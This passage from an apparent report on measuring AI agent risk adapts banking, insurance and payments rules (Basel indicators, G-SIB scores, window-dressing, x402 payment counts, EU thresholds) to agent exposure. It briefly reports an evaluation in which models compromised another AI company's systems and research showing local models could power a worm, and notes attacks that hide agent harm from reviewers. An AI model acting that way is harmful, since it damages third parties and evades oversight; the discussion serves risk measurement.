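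The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2014) proposed a replacement called the business indicator and described it as statistically superior. The indicator uses a bank's financial statements to measure its volume of business. The committee found that a bank's size helped explain its risk, but that the division into business lines did not help significantly. The Basel Committee (2016) later proposed combining the indicator with each bank's own past losses, much as road engineers combine a prediction for similar junctions with one junction's crash record.

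The final standard of 2017 requires capital of 12% of the first €1 billion of the business indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €1 billion starts from €120 million of capital. A bank with an indicator 40 times as large starts from €6.27 billion, about 52 times as much. A multiplier then adjusts the result for past losses, although national supervisors may choose not to apply it.

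US regulators still rely on business volume. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* describes a proposed rule that uses the business indicator as a proxy for business volume. The law firm Moore & Van Allen explains in its overview of the 2026 proposals that regulators also treat the level of activity as a sign of complexity.

In theory, larger banks could lose either more or less per dollar of assets than smaller ones. They can spread the cost of good computer systems and risk management over more business, and supervisors watch them more closely. But their managers may struggle to oversee a more complex organisation, and a bank that expects a government rescue has less reason to be careful.

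*Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?* (Curti, Frame and Mihov, 2020) tested this with confidential records that 38 large US banking companies had given their supervisor. The data covered 299,673 losses of at least $20,000 between 2001 and 2016. Banks with 1% more assets had 1.2% more operational losses, an elasticity of 1.2 as defined for road traffic. At that rate, a bank with twice the assets of another would lose about 15% more per dollar of assets. The companies had between $50 billion and $2.5 trillion in assets, so losses per dollar of assets would roughly double from the smallest to the largest.

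Most of the effect came from failures to meet obligations to clients, faulty products and bad business practices. Losses also tended to persist at the largest banks, while at the smaller ones a bad period was usually followed by a better one. The finding still held in the version that Curti, Frame and Mihov (2022) published in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, which covers 34 companies.

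The study supports size as an indicator, because the banks with the most assets lost more, both in total and per dollar of assets. It doesn't show that breaking up a bank would reduce losses, and it has no data on small banks. Size also leaves much of the variation in losses unexplained. The average bank lost 0.0265% of its assets per quarter, but the standard deviation was almost four times as large, partly because a few very large losses made up much of the total.

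Growth may indicate risk that size alone does not. In *Haste Makes Waste*, Frame, McLemore and Mihov found that faster-growing banks had higher operational losses per dollar of assets and more extreme losses. For agents, this suggests recording how quickly a deployment is growing as well as how large it is. A shop whose agent went from 1,000 to 100,000 runs a month may not have had time to train enough clerks to check its work.

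### Whether risk weights improve a prediction

Bank supervisors have argued for decades about whether to adjust exposure for estimated risk. The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total assets, so a euro of government bonds counts the same as a euro lent to a restaurant. A risk-weighted ratio first multiplies each asset by a weight meant to reflect its risk.

Suppose two banks each have €5 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets, so both have a leverage ratio of 5%. If the first holds mainly government bonds, its assets may count as only €25 billion after risk weighting, which gives a risk-weighted capital ratio of 20%. If the second lends mainly to small firms and its assets count as €80 billion, its ratio is 6.25%. If the risk weights are right, the second bank is much weaker than the first, even though their leverage ratios are equal.

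Risk weights can be wrong, however. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many mortgage securities had low weights and then lost much of their value. Large banks could also calculate some weights with their own models, which gave them a reason to prefer models that produced low weights.

The evidence on whether simple or risk-weighted capital ratios better predict bank failure depends on the banks and the period. In a 2000 paper, Estrella, Park and Peristiani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied US banks from 1988 to 1993. Simple ratios predicted failure about as well as risk-weighted ones over one or two years, while risk-weighted ratios tended to do better over longer periods. A 2014 study by Aikman and colleagues at the Bank of England and elsewhere covered 116 large banks from around the world. It found that the leverage ratio, a simple measure, was better than the risk-weighted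 ratio at separating the banks that failed in the financial crisis from those that survived.

Aikman and colleagues also found in simulations that simple methods could beat complex ones when data were scarce or extreme losses were common. Both conditions apply to new AI agents. Ranking agents by runs alone may therefore work better than ranking them by runs multiplied by an estimated hazard rate, if those estimates are poor enough.

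A strong argument for risk weights is that a simple ratio changes behaviour once it becomes a rule. If bonds and risky loans require the same capital, a bank has an incentive to swap the bonds for the loans. A limit on the number of times an agent can run could similarly lead a company to save those runs for its largest payments. Since 2018, international standards have set binding minimums for both simple and risk-weighted ratios, so that each limits the damage from errors in the other.

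### Scores for the most important banks

The Basel Committee also scores the world's largest banks to identify which are globally systemically important. The score measures how much a bank's failure would damage the world economy and leaves out how likely the bank is to fail. It corresponds to loss given default for the whole financial system.

For each indicator, the committee divides a bank's amount by the total for all banks in its sample:

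**indicator score = bank's amount / total for the sample × 10,000**

A bank with 2% of the total for an indicator gets 200 points for that indicator. Its overall score is a weighted average across 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links with other institutions, how hard the bank's services are to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. Banks with at least 130 points go on the list, and higher scores put them in groups with higher capital requirements. Qi Ning (2026) reports in the Chinese news outlet Yicai that the November 2026 list has 29 banks and that JPMorgan Chase is the only one in the highest occupied group.

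Silicon Valley Bank shows what such a score leaves out. The bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and was not on the list. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance, so most depositors had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. It also had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion.

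The failure is consistent with a low score, because the score doesn't forecast survival. Neither capital ratio would have given a warning. At the end of 2022, the parent company's main risk-weighted ratio was about 12% and its leverage ratio about 8%, both well above the minimum. The rules let it exclude the unrealised losses from its capital.

The argument that the score understated the damage is stronger. Two days after the closure, US authorities invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all depositors, including uninsured ones. But they were worried about runs on other US banks, while the list concerns the global system. Credit Suisse, which was on the list, needed a rescue the following week. An inspector would have needed other information to identify banks about to fail, such as their share of uninsured deposits, their losses on bonds, or how fast their assets had grown (Silicon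 Valley Bank's had roughly tripled in two years).

A company could score its agents by potential damage in the same way. An agent that can empty the main bank account would rank high even if it had never made a mistake. The scores would help the company decide where to limit losses, but it would still need tests and error records to find the agents most likely to fail.

### Shrinking before the count

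The Basel Committee calculates the scores from data for the end of each bank's financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days around that date, a practice called window-dressing.

Suppose a bank has 2.33% of the sample's total for every indicator, which gives it a score of 233. The notional value of derivatives has a weight of one fifteenth, so if the bank cuts its derivatives by a quarter, its score falls by about 4 points to 229, just below the boundary at 230 between two groups. Its required capital then falls by 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or €2.5 billion for a bank with €500 billion of them. The bank is hardly less important than before, because notional value is so loosely related to the money at risk.

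Banks do seem to respond in this way. Researchers who compared banks' behaviour before and after the scoring rules took effect attributed about half of the year-end fall in derivatives' notional value to the rules. This half was roughly €30 trillion, or about 5% of the global market. Banks also shrink at year-end for other reasons, so the whole fall would have overstated window-dressing. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, notes that Federal Reserve Board research also found window-dressing among US banks.

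The obvious remedy is to measure more often. Finadium, a research firm, reports that the Basel Committee consulted on replacing year-end values with averages over the year. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October, together with a consultation on the whole scoring method. US regulators have proposed daily measurement.

How often banks measure makes a large difference. In the example, suppose the cut lasts for two weeks around the end of the year.

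| Illustration: how the rules measure derivatives | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| Year-end value | 3.9 points |
| Average of four quarter-end values | 1.0 points |
| Average of twelve month-end values | 0.3 points |
| Average of daily values | 0.15 points |

Daily averages would take little extra work for agents, because companies that log every run already have the dates. With daily averages, a company could not lower its reported exposure by pausing its agents on the day of the count, but it could still do so by logging a day's work as a single run.

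### What insurers look for in an exposure base

An exposure base is the unit insurers use to calculate premiums. It is usually one car insured for one year in car insurance, and the employer's payroll in insurance for injuries at work. According to *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook by Werner and Modlin for the Casualty Actuarial Society, an exposure base should be directly proportional to expected loss and practical, which means objective, cheap to obtain and easy to verify. The textbook treats resistance to manipulation as part of being practical. It also advises insurers to consider what the industry has used before, since a change can disrupt prices and make old data hard to use.

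These criteria can conflict. Miles driven are more closely related to crashes than years of car ownership are, but drivers who estimate their own mileage may understate it. Devices that record mileage reduce that problem. An agent's logs could likewise reduce underreporting of runs or payments, provided the insurer can get the logs from someone other than the customer.

A measure can rise with expected losses without being proportional to them. A €400,000 house usually costs more to insure than a €200,000 house, but rarely twice as much, because many claims are for damage to one room. Insurers therefore tend to use one house insured for one year as the exposure base and adjust the price for the house's value. For AI agents that make payments, an insurer could charge per thousand payments and adjust the price for the payment limit, instead of assuming that doubling the limit doubles the loss.

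Existing exposure bases may work badly for agents. A company that replaces clerks with an agent reduces its payroll, so a liability premium based on payroll would fall just as the agent took on more of the work. Trout and colleagues report that most of the AI risk insurers carry falls under "silent coverage", meaning older policies cover it without mentioning it or charging for it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risk.

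Trout and colleagues would price policies that explicitly cover agents using performance tests, usage data from model suppliers, and each system's specifications and safeguards. Usage is the exposure base, while the tests and safeguards help estimate the hazard rate and severity. It makes sense to combine them because an insurer that looked only at usage would charge careful and careless customers the same price. Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can just wait for claims data, since the length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. By the time an insurer had enough claims, many would concern agents that customers no longer used.

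An insurer could price every policy correctly and still take on too much risk in total. According to Trout and colleagues, three suppliers provide the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could cause claims from many customers at once. They want insurers to add up their exposure across all policies and, for now, to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model supplier. The exclusion protects insurers but leaves customers without cover for some of the largest losses.

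The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures agents, and several other contributors work for insurers or brokers. They have a commercial interest in concluding that agents are insurable and existing policies are inadequate. The pricing proposals may still be right, but only claims data from insured agents can show whether the test scores predict losses.

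### Translating credit risk to agents

Nagaraj and Lee, who both work for the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, adapt the credit-loss formula to AI agents:

**expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius**

The calculation covers one episode, such as a customer's session with the refund agent. The probability of harmful action is the chance that at least one step in the episode does harm. The blast radius is how much a harmful action could reach, for example the number of customer records.

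Severity takes the place of loss given default, with detection and repair in the role of recovery:

**severity = magnitude × (1 − chance of detection in time × chance of repair once detected)**

Suppose an agent can leak 1,000 records, each leaked record would cost €5, and the company detects 80% of leaks in time and can repair 75% of those. The company then avoids 60% of the damage, so severity is €2 per record. If one session in 1,000 leads to a leak, expected harm is €2 per session. Magnitude has to be the damage per record, because using the damage from the whole leak would count the blast radius twice. Expected harm for a month is the harm per session multiplied by the number of sessions that month, which is exposure in the sense of runs.

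Nagaraj and Lee treat dormant permissions like undrawn credit. For example, an agent may normally read 2,000 customer records but have permission to read 50,000. Applying the 40% from the credit example would give an exposure of 2,000 + 40% × 48,000 = 21,200 records. Nobody has a history of agent failures from which to estimate such a percentage. It probably also depends on what goes wrong, because an attacker who controls the agent may try to read every record, while an ordinary mistake may affect only one. An agent can also use all its permissions within minutes, whereas borrowers take time to draw on their credit and a bank can sometimes cut the line.

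The comparison with credit fails in several ways. One affects the arithmetic, because an attack can at once make a harmful action more likely, hide it from the people who would have repaired it, and extend what the agent can reach. Multiplying the three averages then gives far too low a result, as in the invented example below.

| Illustration | Share of sessions | Chance of harmful action | Share of loss not recovered | Money within reach | Expected harm per session |
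|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | 97% | 0.1% | 20% | €100 | €0.02 |
| Sessions under attack | 3% | 10% | 80% | €1,000 | €80 |
| Average over all sessions | | 0.397% | 21.8% | €127 | €2.42 |

Multiplying the three averages gives only €0.11, less than a twentieth of the true expected harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, the true expected harm was $1,775, about twice the $838 obtained by multiplying the averages. Attacks affected 3% of all simulated sessions but 98% of the worst 1%.

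Attackers also adapt to defences, so past failure rates may be a worse guide for agents than past default rates are for loans. A person can question a credit model's estimate before lending, but an agent may make a payment before anyone can question it.

Nagaraj and Lee's most far-reaching objection is that agents have no equivalent of bank capital. A euro of capital can absorb a euro lost on any loan, but leaked data, mistaken payments and broken rules have no common unit. A company can't use spare capacity for reviewing payments to undo a leak. Some harm is also irreversible, and they argue that a company has to make the actions that cause it impossible, for instance by withholding a permission.

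This goes a little too far if it means that money is useless. Courts and insurers put a price on privacy breaches and injuries, and the payment helps victims even though it can't undo the harm. The proof that only prevention works also depends on the assumption that human review can't stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention where this assumption fails. For example, a clerk can stop a refund if they must approve it before the money leaves, but not if they only read a report the next morning.

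Nagaraj and Lee also simulated a group of 256 agents and calculated how much protection each agent would need against a loss at the 99% level. This was $153 per agent when failures were independent and $782 when the agents shared a model and so often failed together. As with the 1,000 credit lines, the number of agents was the same in both cases. They chose all these parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate any from real deployments, so the fivefold difference is not a forecast.

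## Counting users, people affected and transactions

Banks and insurers can usually find exposure in a contract or an account, but public figures on AI agents are mostly counts of users, organisations or payments, and "users" can mean several things. Any figure for deployment breadth (how widely an agent is used) therefore also needs a stated unit.

### Installs, users, organisations and runs

| Measure | What it counts | Who can see it | Main weakness |
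|---|---|---|---|
| Installs | Copies that people have downloaded or added to an account | App stores and software registries | Includes copies nobody uses |
| Active users | People who used the agent in a set period | The company that runs the service | One user may start one run or thousands |
| Deploying organisations | Firms and public bodies that run the agent | Model suppliers, for their direct customers | A bakery and a bank each count as one |
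| Agent runs | Tasks, from the first message to the last reply | The deployer, from its logs | Companies may define a run differently |

Suppose a software company sells a booking agent to 200 clinics. Clinic staff install it 3,000 times, and in a given month 900 people use it and start 60,000 runs. If the clinics let the agent work through its backlog every night, runs may double while the other three numbers stay the same. Runs are the best of the four for estimating opportunities for error, but the hardest for an outsider to see.

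Few companies publish how many people use their agents, how many people the agents affect or how many transactions they make. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that Muse, Meta's agent system, quickly passed four million users after its release in September 2026. ChatGPT's search function has about 40 times as many users in the EU alone, but a search normally only returns an answer, while an agent can also act. The Muse figure doesn't show how many people kept using it or what they let their agents do.

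Spending is sometimes used as a proxy for usage. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, but that figure includes chatbots and also depends on prices. Downloads of agent tools are another proxy, with the same weakness as installs.

The number of services on offer can far exceed the number people use. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services without a person at a checkout. The payments are usually in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency, and are recorded on public ledgers called blockchains. In June 2026, a catalogue of services for agents to buy had 25,163 entries on Base, a blockchain built by the crypto company Coinbase. These entries led to only 811 different recipients, of which 624 had ever received a payment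 and 249 had earned at least $10. The catalogue lists sellers rather than agents, but a count of installed agents could be just as misleading about use.

Counting organisations is difficult too, because one organisation can look like many. On Base, the 112 busiest paying wallets made just over half of the x402 payments. Ling and colleagues traced wallets to their operators and found that three operators made more than half of the payments. A regulator who counted wallets would have greatly overestimated how many organisations made most of the payments.

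Model suppliers' records leave out agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang point out that this makes it harder for developers to observe incidents. Runs are also harder for them to observe.

### When many deployments share a model

Breadth can show roughly how many failures to expect, but not whether they will come one at a time or all at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each use an agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. The expected number of failures is 10 a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so most years would have between 4 and 16 failures.

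Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same model and only a fault in that model can cause a failure. Each year there is a 1% chance that every firm fails, and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is still 10 a year, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 100.

| Illustration: 1,000 firms | Expected failures a year | Standard deviation | Chance of a year without failures |
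|---|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 10 | 3 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Each firm has a 0.9% risk of its own and a 0.1% shared risk | 10 | 31 | 1 in 8,400 |
| Three equally large suppliers, each of which can fail all its customers | 10 | 57 | 97% |
| One supplier, which can fail all its customers | 10 | 100 | 99% |

The second row is probably the most realistic, because firms also make their own mistakes. Only a tenth of the risk is shared, but the standard deviation is ten times what it would be if failures were independent. In 999 years out of 1,000, the shared fault doesn't occur and the record looks like that of independent firms with about nine failures a year.

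Clean records are even less informative if all the risk is shared. Ten years without a failure at 1,000 firms may look like 10,000 independent trials, which would put the yearly failure rate below 0.03% by the 3/n rule. But if all the risk comes from one shared model, those records amount to ten trials at most, and ten clean trials can't rule out a yearly failure rate of 25%.

For suppliers of different sizes, the standard deviation depends on their market shares, s₁, s₂ and so on:

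**standard deviation = N × √(p × (1 − p)) × √(s₁² + s₂² + …)**

N is the number of firms and p is the yearly chance that a supplier fails. The formula assumes that suppliers fail independently and that each failure affects all of a supplier's customers. Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers are behind more than 80% of deployments, so the sum of squared shares is at least 0.8²/3, or 0.21. The standard deviation in the example would then be at least 46 if those three were equally large, and higher if one of them dominated.

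Sharing a model can also make failures rarer, because a large supplier can afford more testing than 1,000 separate firms. If sharing halved the yearly risk to 0.5%, the expected number of failures would fall to five, but the standard deviation would still be about 70. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is when failures coincide. Patients may be able to go to another clinic if one clinic's booking agent fails, but that doesn't help if every clinic's agent has failed. Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage costs the economy several trillion dollars, because it sets off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows why adding up separate losses may understate the damage from a common failure.

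Agents can share payment services as well as models. Companies called facilitators submit each x402 payment to the blockchain. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an investigation by the blockchain data company Bitquery, found that 20 wallets submitted nine out of ten payments on Base. One wallet had funded all 20 in the same instalments, so Bitquery treats them as a single system. That system served 74,942 sellers, who could all lose most of their agent customers at once if it stopped working.

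An inspector worried about failures that affect many companies at once should therefore add up exposure by model, facilitator and other shared components, as well as by company. A company can reduce its own risk by keeping a second model ready, but only if its agent works with both and the two models don't run on the same cloud service.

### People who never chose the agent

The 900 users at the clinics are staff. If the clinics have 400,000 patients, the agent may affect more than 400 people for every user. The patients didn't choose the agent and may not know that it moves their appointments. The same is true of job applicants whom an agent screens, people who receive its emails, and customers whose old orders are in a database it can read.

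Counting only an agent's users is a problem for measurement as well as fairness. Users can often see a mistake, complain and stop using the agent. A patient who never receives an appointment reminder that an agent should have sent may blame the clinic or assume they forgot the date. Harm to people who don't use the agent is therefore probably less likely to reach an incident database, so user counts and incident counts may both omit them.

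To count people affected, a company has to decide how to treat repeated contact. An agent that sends a million messages to 50,000 people affects 50,000 people but has a million opportunities to send something wrong or private. The company can count distinct recipients from its own logs. A regulator can't get an accurate total by adding up different companies' counts, though, because many people will be included in more than one.

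Some agents can harm people without having any ordinary users. Matias and Zhang describe a security evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which the safeguards were too weak to stop the models from compromising another AI company's systems. They are more worried by the work of University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June that AI models anyone can run locally could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. Such a worm would affect the owners of infected devices, and no supplier's user count would include them.

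Matias and Zhang wrote in response to New York's RAISE Act, which defines the most advanced models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that autonomy, deployment context and tool use would be better criteria for identifying risk. Deployment context would include the patients at the clinics, whereas a training threshold classifies a model the same way whether or not it is used to book appointments.

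### What a head count missed in the CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how well head counts indicate risk when many systems fail from the same cause, although it involved security software rather than AI agents. CrowdStrike's software has deep access to Windows so that it can block attacks. On 19 July, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed computers and kept many from restarting. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

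The damage was out of proportion to that share, because many of the machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the outage hit about a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. It put their direct losses at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. That figure comes from a model rather than the companies' accounts. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, disrupting passengers who had no say in which security software it used.

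The affected share is under 1% when counting machines and about 25% when counting large companies, so the count of companies gives a better idea of the software's importance. But neither count distinguishes a computer that an airline needs to assign crews from one in a meeting room. Making that distinction requires finding out which services stop when a machine stops, and how many people depend on them.

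The number of machines was still useful for estimating how far a bad update could spread, though not how severe its effects would be. An inspector who had counted the computers receiving updates from the same source would have known that one mistake could reach millions of them.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Staff had to fix many of them by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online. Delta took several days longer to recover than its main rivals, which suggests that vulnerability varied even between similar companies. Similarly, a supplier might correct an agent's faulty model within an hour, while a clinic might need a week to find out which appointments the agent had moved.

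### Reach thresholds in EU law

The reach thresholds in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act differ in what they count and how much effect crossing them has.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act, Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Average monthly active users in the EU | Registered business users established in the EU |
| Threshold | 45 million | 10,000 |
| Applies to | An online platform or search engine | A general-purpose AI model |
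| Effect | Designation, which brings extra duties | A presumption on one of several criteria |

The threshold in the Digital Services Act is about a tenth of the EU's population. ChatGPT's search function is far above it, but Reddit and Roblox, which were designated on the same day, are much closer. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports 57.2 million monthly users for Reddit and 48 million for Roblox. The yearly risk assessments for all three must cover children, elections and users' mental health, among other things. The companies must also undergo independent audits and share data with regulators and approved researchers, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

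Roblox is only about 7% above the threshold. A similar service with 44 million users would avoid these duties despite being hardly less risky. However, ChatGPT's figure is a six-month average, so a company couldn't get below the threshold by briefly losing users, as some banks do by shrinking at year-end.

The AI Act's threshold has a weaker effect, because the European Commission weighs the presumption together with the other criteria. The developer has further duties only if the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk. These duties include testing the model, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, are still in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, changing two other annexes and adding a new one, but it did not change Annex XIII.

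The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so a threshold of 10,000 is about one in 3,000. Almost any widely sold model would meet it, which is acceptable for a first filter. The wording refers to businesses that can use the model, whether or not they do, so the number is closer to a count of installs than of active users.

The business threshold is better suited to failures shared by many agents because it applies to the model. If 10,000 firms build their own agents on one model, each agent may have few users, but a fault in the model could affect them all. The Digital Services Act counts the users of a single service, so it would treat each agent separately, if it covered them at all. Neither threshold counts people who are affected but aren't users, or the number of actions an agent takes for each user.

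### Number, value, speed and reversibility

Transactions are closer than users to what an agent does, but a monthly total doesn't show important differences in risk. A thousand payments of €1 and one payment of €1,000 have the same total value, but the small payments give an agent a thousand chances to make a mistake, while one mistake on the large payment can lose the full €1,000. The total also leaves out how fast the agent pays and whether anyone can get the money back.

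Speed determines how much an agent can lose before someone stops it:

**loss before a stop = payments per minute × average value × minutes until the stop**

Suppose an agent makes 50 payments a minute, worth €40 each, and a fault makes every payment wrong. If it takes half an hour to stop the agent, the loss is 50 × €40 × 30 = €60,000. If the fault affects only 2% of payments, the loss is €40 a minute instead of €2,000, but people are also less likely to notice the fault. After 25 hours, the loss would again be €60,000.

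Two agents with the same daily volume can carry very different risks. In the invented example below, each makes 3,000 payments of €40 a day, and the fault again makes every payment wrong.

| Illustration | Daily value | Payments per minute | Loss in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments spread over 24 hours | €120,000 | About 2 | €2,500 |
| All payments within one hour | €120,000 | 50 | €60,000 |

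A company can reduce the possible loss by slowing the agent down, lowering the payment limit or detecting faults sooner. An account limit like the refund agent's €5,000 also helps, because the faster agent would spend that much in two and a half minutes, before most people could react.

Alarms designed for human payments may not work for agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that agents' payments are often smaller than almost any value limit and more frequent than almost any count limit. An alarm for large payments would then never go off, while one for frequent payments would go off constantly. A limit on total value per hour avoids both problems.

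The final loss also depends on how much the company can recover. Few agent actions seem to be irreversible, but a stablecoin payment usually is unless the recipient agrees to return the money. Card payments have established dispute procedures, but according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research that Visa funded, these procedures are designed for human speed and one clear order. When agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, there is no settled way to undo a payment that went wrong.

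A low refund rate doesn't prove that few purchases go wrong. Bitquery examined a checkout system on Base that holds buyers' money until a sale is complete. In August 2026 the system completed 168,413 sales and refunded 70, about 4 in 10,000, and Bitquery infers that buyers were keeping what they bought. That is plausible if people checked their purchases, but if agents did the buying, the low rate could also mean that nobody checked.

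### A payments rule that ties limits to measured fraud

EU payments law already allows payment providers more exposure when they have evidence of safety. Banks and other providers normally have to confirm a customer's identity with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, which is called strong customer authentication. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows a provider to skip this for low-risk online payments up to a limit, which is higher for providers with less fraud.

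| Largest payment exempt from strong authentication | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of fraudulent online payments by the value of all its online payments of that type over 90 days. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. The provider must also check each payment for warning signs, such as unusual spending or malware, even if its fraud rate is low.

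A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can exempt payments of up to €250. If the rate then rises to 0.08%, the provider must tell its regulator immediately. After two quarters above 0.06%, it loses the €250 limit but can still exempt payments of up to €100. It can return to the higher limit after one quarter at or below 0.06%, once it has notified the regulator and provided evidence. Auditors check the fraud figures at least once a year.

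New providers can use a separate exemption for online payments of up to €30, which applies whatever the provider's fraud rate. The customer's payments since the last authentication must total no more than €100 or number no more than five. A shop could similarly let its refund agent issue small refunds from the first day and larger ones only after the agent has a good record.

The rule sets no minimum number of payments, so a small provider can qualify by luck. A version for agents should avoid this weakness. A provider that handles 1,000 equal payments a quarter, each with a 0.13% chance of being fraudulent, has a 27% chance of seeing no fraud and meeting the strictest standard. By the 3/n rule, a provider would need about 2,300 payments without fraud to show a rate below 0.13%, 5,000 for 0.06% and 30,000 for 0.01%. A shop could require that much evidence before each increase in its agent's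 limit.

The fraud rate also combines payments with and without strong authentication. Suppose 90% of a provider's payments by value are authenticated and have a fraud rate of 0.01%, while the exempt 10% have a rate of 0.4%. The overall rate is 0.049%, low enough for the €250 limit, although the rate is 40 times as high for the exempt payments. Providers must record the two groups separately, so a regulator can ask for the breakdown. Similarly, the relevant rate for an agent is the one for actions nobody reviewed.

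The greatest difference is in detection. People usually notice when money disappears from their account, so most payment fraud eventually enters the statistics. But a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to report it, so the shop would have to audit a random sample of refunds before it could rely on a low error rate.

*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on replacement payments legislation on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none. The European Parliament still has to vote on the text, so the 2018 rule applies for now.

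### How much agents actually pay

Visa distinguishes purchases that agents make for people, such as flights, from small payments between programs. The purchases mostly go through card networks, which don't publish individual transactions. The small payments often use blockchains, where anyone can count them. The available figures therefore mainly cover x402 payments and leave out much of what agents may be buying.

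Even for x402, the totals differ widely.

| Source | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, without known test and artificial activity | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Bitquery, five blockchains | August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

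Bitquery's value is so high because it counts every payment that uses the same kind of signed authorisation as x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that nothing on the blockchain distinguishes x402 payments from others of this kind, so such a count is only an upper bound. Ling and colleagues kept only payments submitted by known x402 facilitators, which removed about 3% of the payments on Base but 94% of their value.

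In August, 88% of the money in Bitquery's total went through a single contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains. Counting payments instead of money also reverses the ranking of the blockchains. Base had 53% of the payments and 1.4% of the money, while Arbitrum had 1.9% of the payments and 90% of the money. An inspector who ranked them by value would start with Arbitrum, where almost all the money was in transfers unrelated to agents.

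Bitquery attributes 71% of the payments to agents, counting any software that pays without a person's approval, whether or not it uses AI. Two repeating patterns, one on Base and one on Polygon, made up 83% of these payments. Bitquery puts the value of all agent payments on the two blockchains at about $57,000, but the 5.7 million one-cent payments in the Polygon pattern alone add up to that, so the true total must be higher.

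Many x402 payments may not be purchases. Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from and where it went, and sorted the payments on Base into three groups.

| Payments on Base | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Payer and recipient belong to the same group of linked wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
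| No link found between payer and recipient | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Most of the first group came from three wallets that made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. The second group is harder to judge. One operator funded 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to the operator's collection point, and that collection point returned 98% of the money to the source. But a legitimate company that manages wallets for its customers' agents could also fund those wallets from one account, so some of these payments may reflect real demand.

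Ling and colleagues therefore give a range from $187,861, the amount that demonstrably went from apparently unconnected payers to services in the catalogue, to $20.3 million, the most that can't be shown to be artificial. Visa's $15.0 million is within that range, though it covers a different period and more blockchains.

Hodge tried to separate agents from ordinary automated scripts. After removing self-payments and other suspicious flows, he was left with $25.6 million, of which 0.6% to 7.5% (roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million) appeared to come from agents. He assumed that agents pay varying prices while scripts keep paying the same one, so his estimate would miss an agent that buys only one service.

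The payment count is easy to inflate because facilitators usually pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each. Companies have a reason to overstate their exposure when they want to attract investors or earn rewards, and to understate it when they face inspection.

Inflated exposure also makes a service look safer. Suppose an x402 service records ten disputes per million payments, and 85% of the payments are between linked wallets and never lead to a dispute. The remaining payments have a dispute rate of about 67 per million.

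## Autonomy level as an indicator

A count of transactions doesn't show whether anyone checked them. An autonomy level could, but different ways of measuring autonomy can give the same agent very different scores.

### Three ways to measure autonomy

One method is to classify an agent by the role it leaves to its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, with examples from June 2025.

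| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
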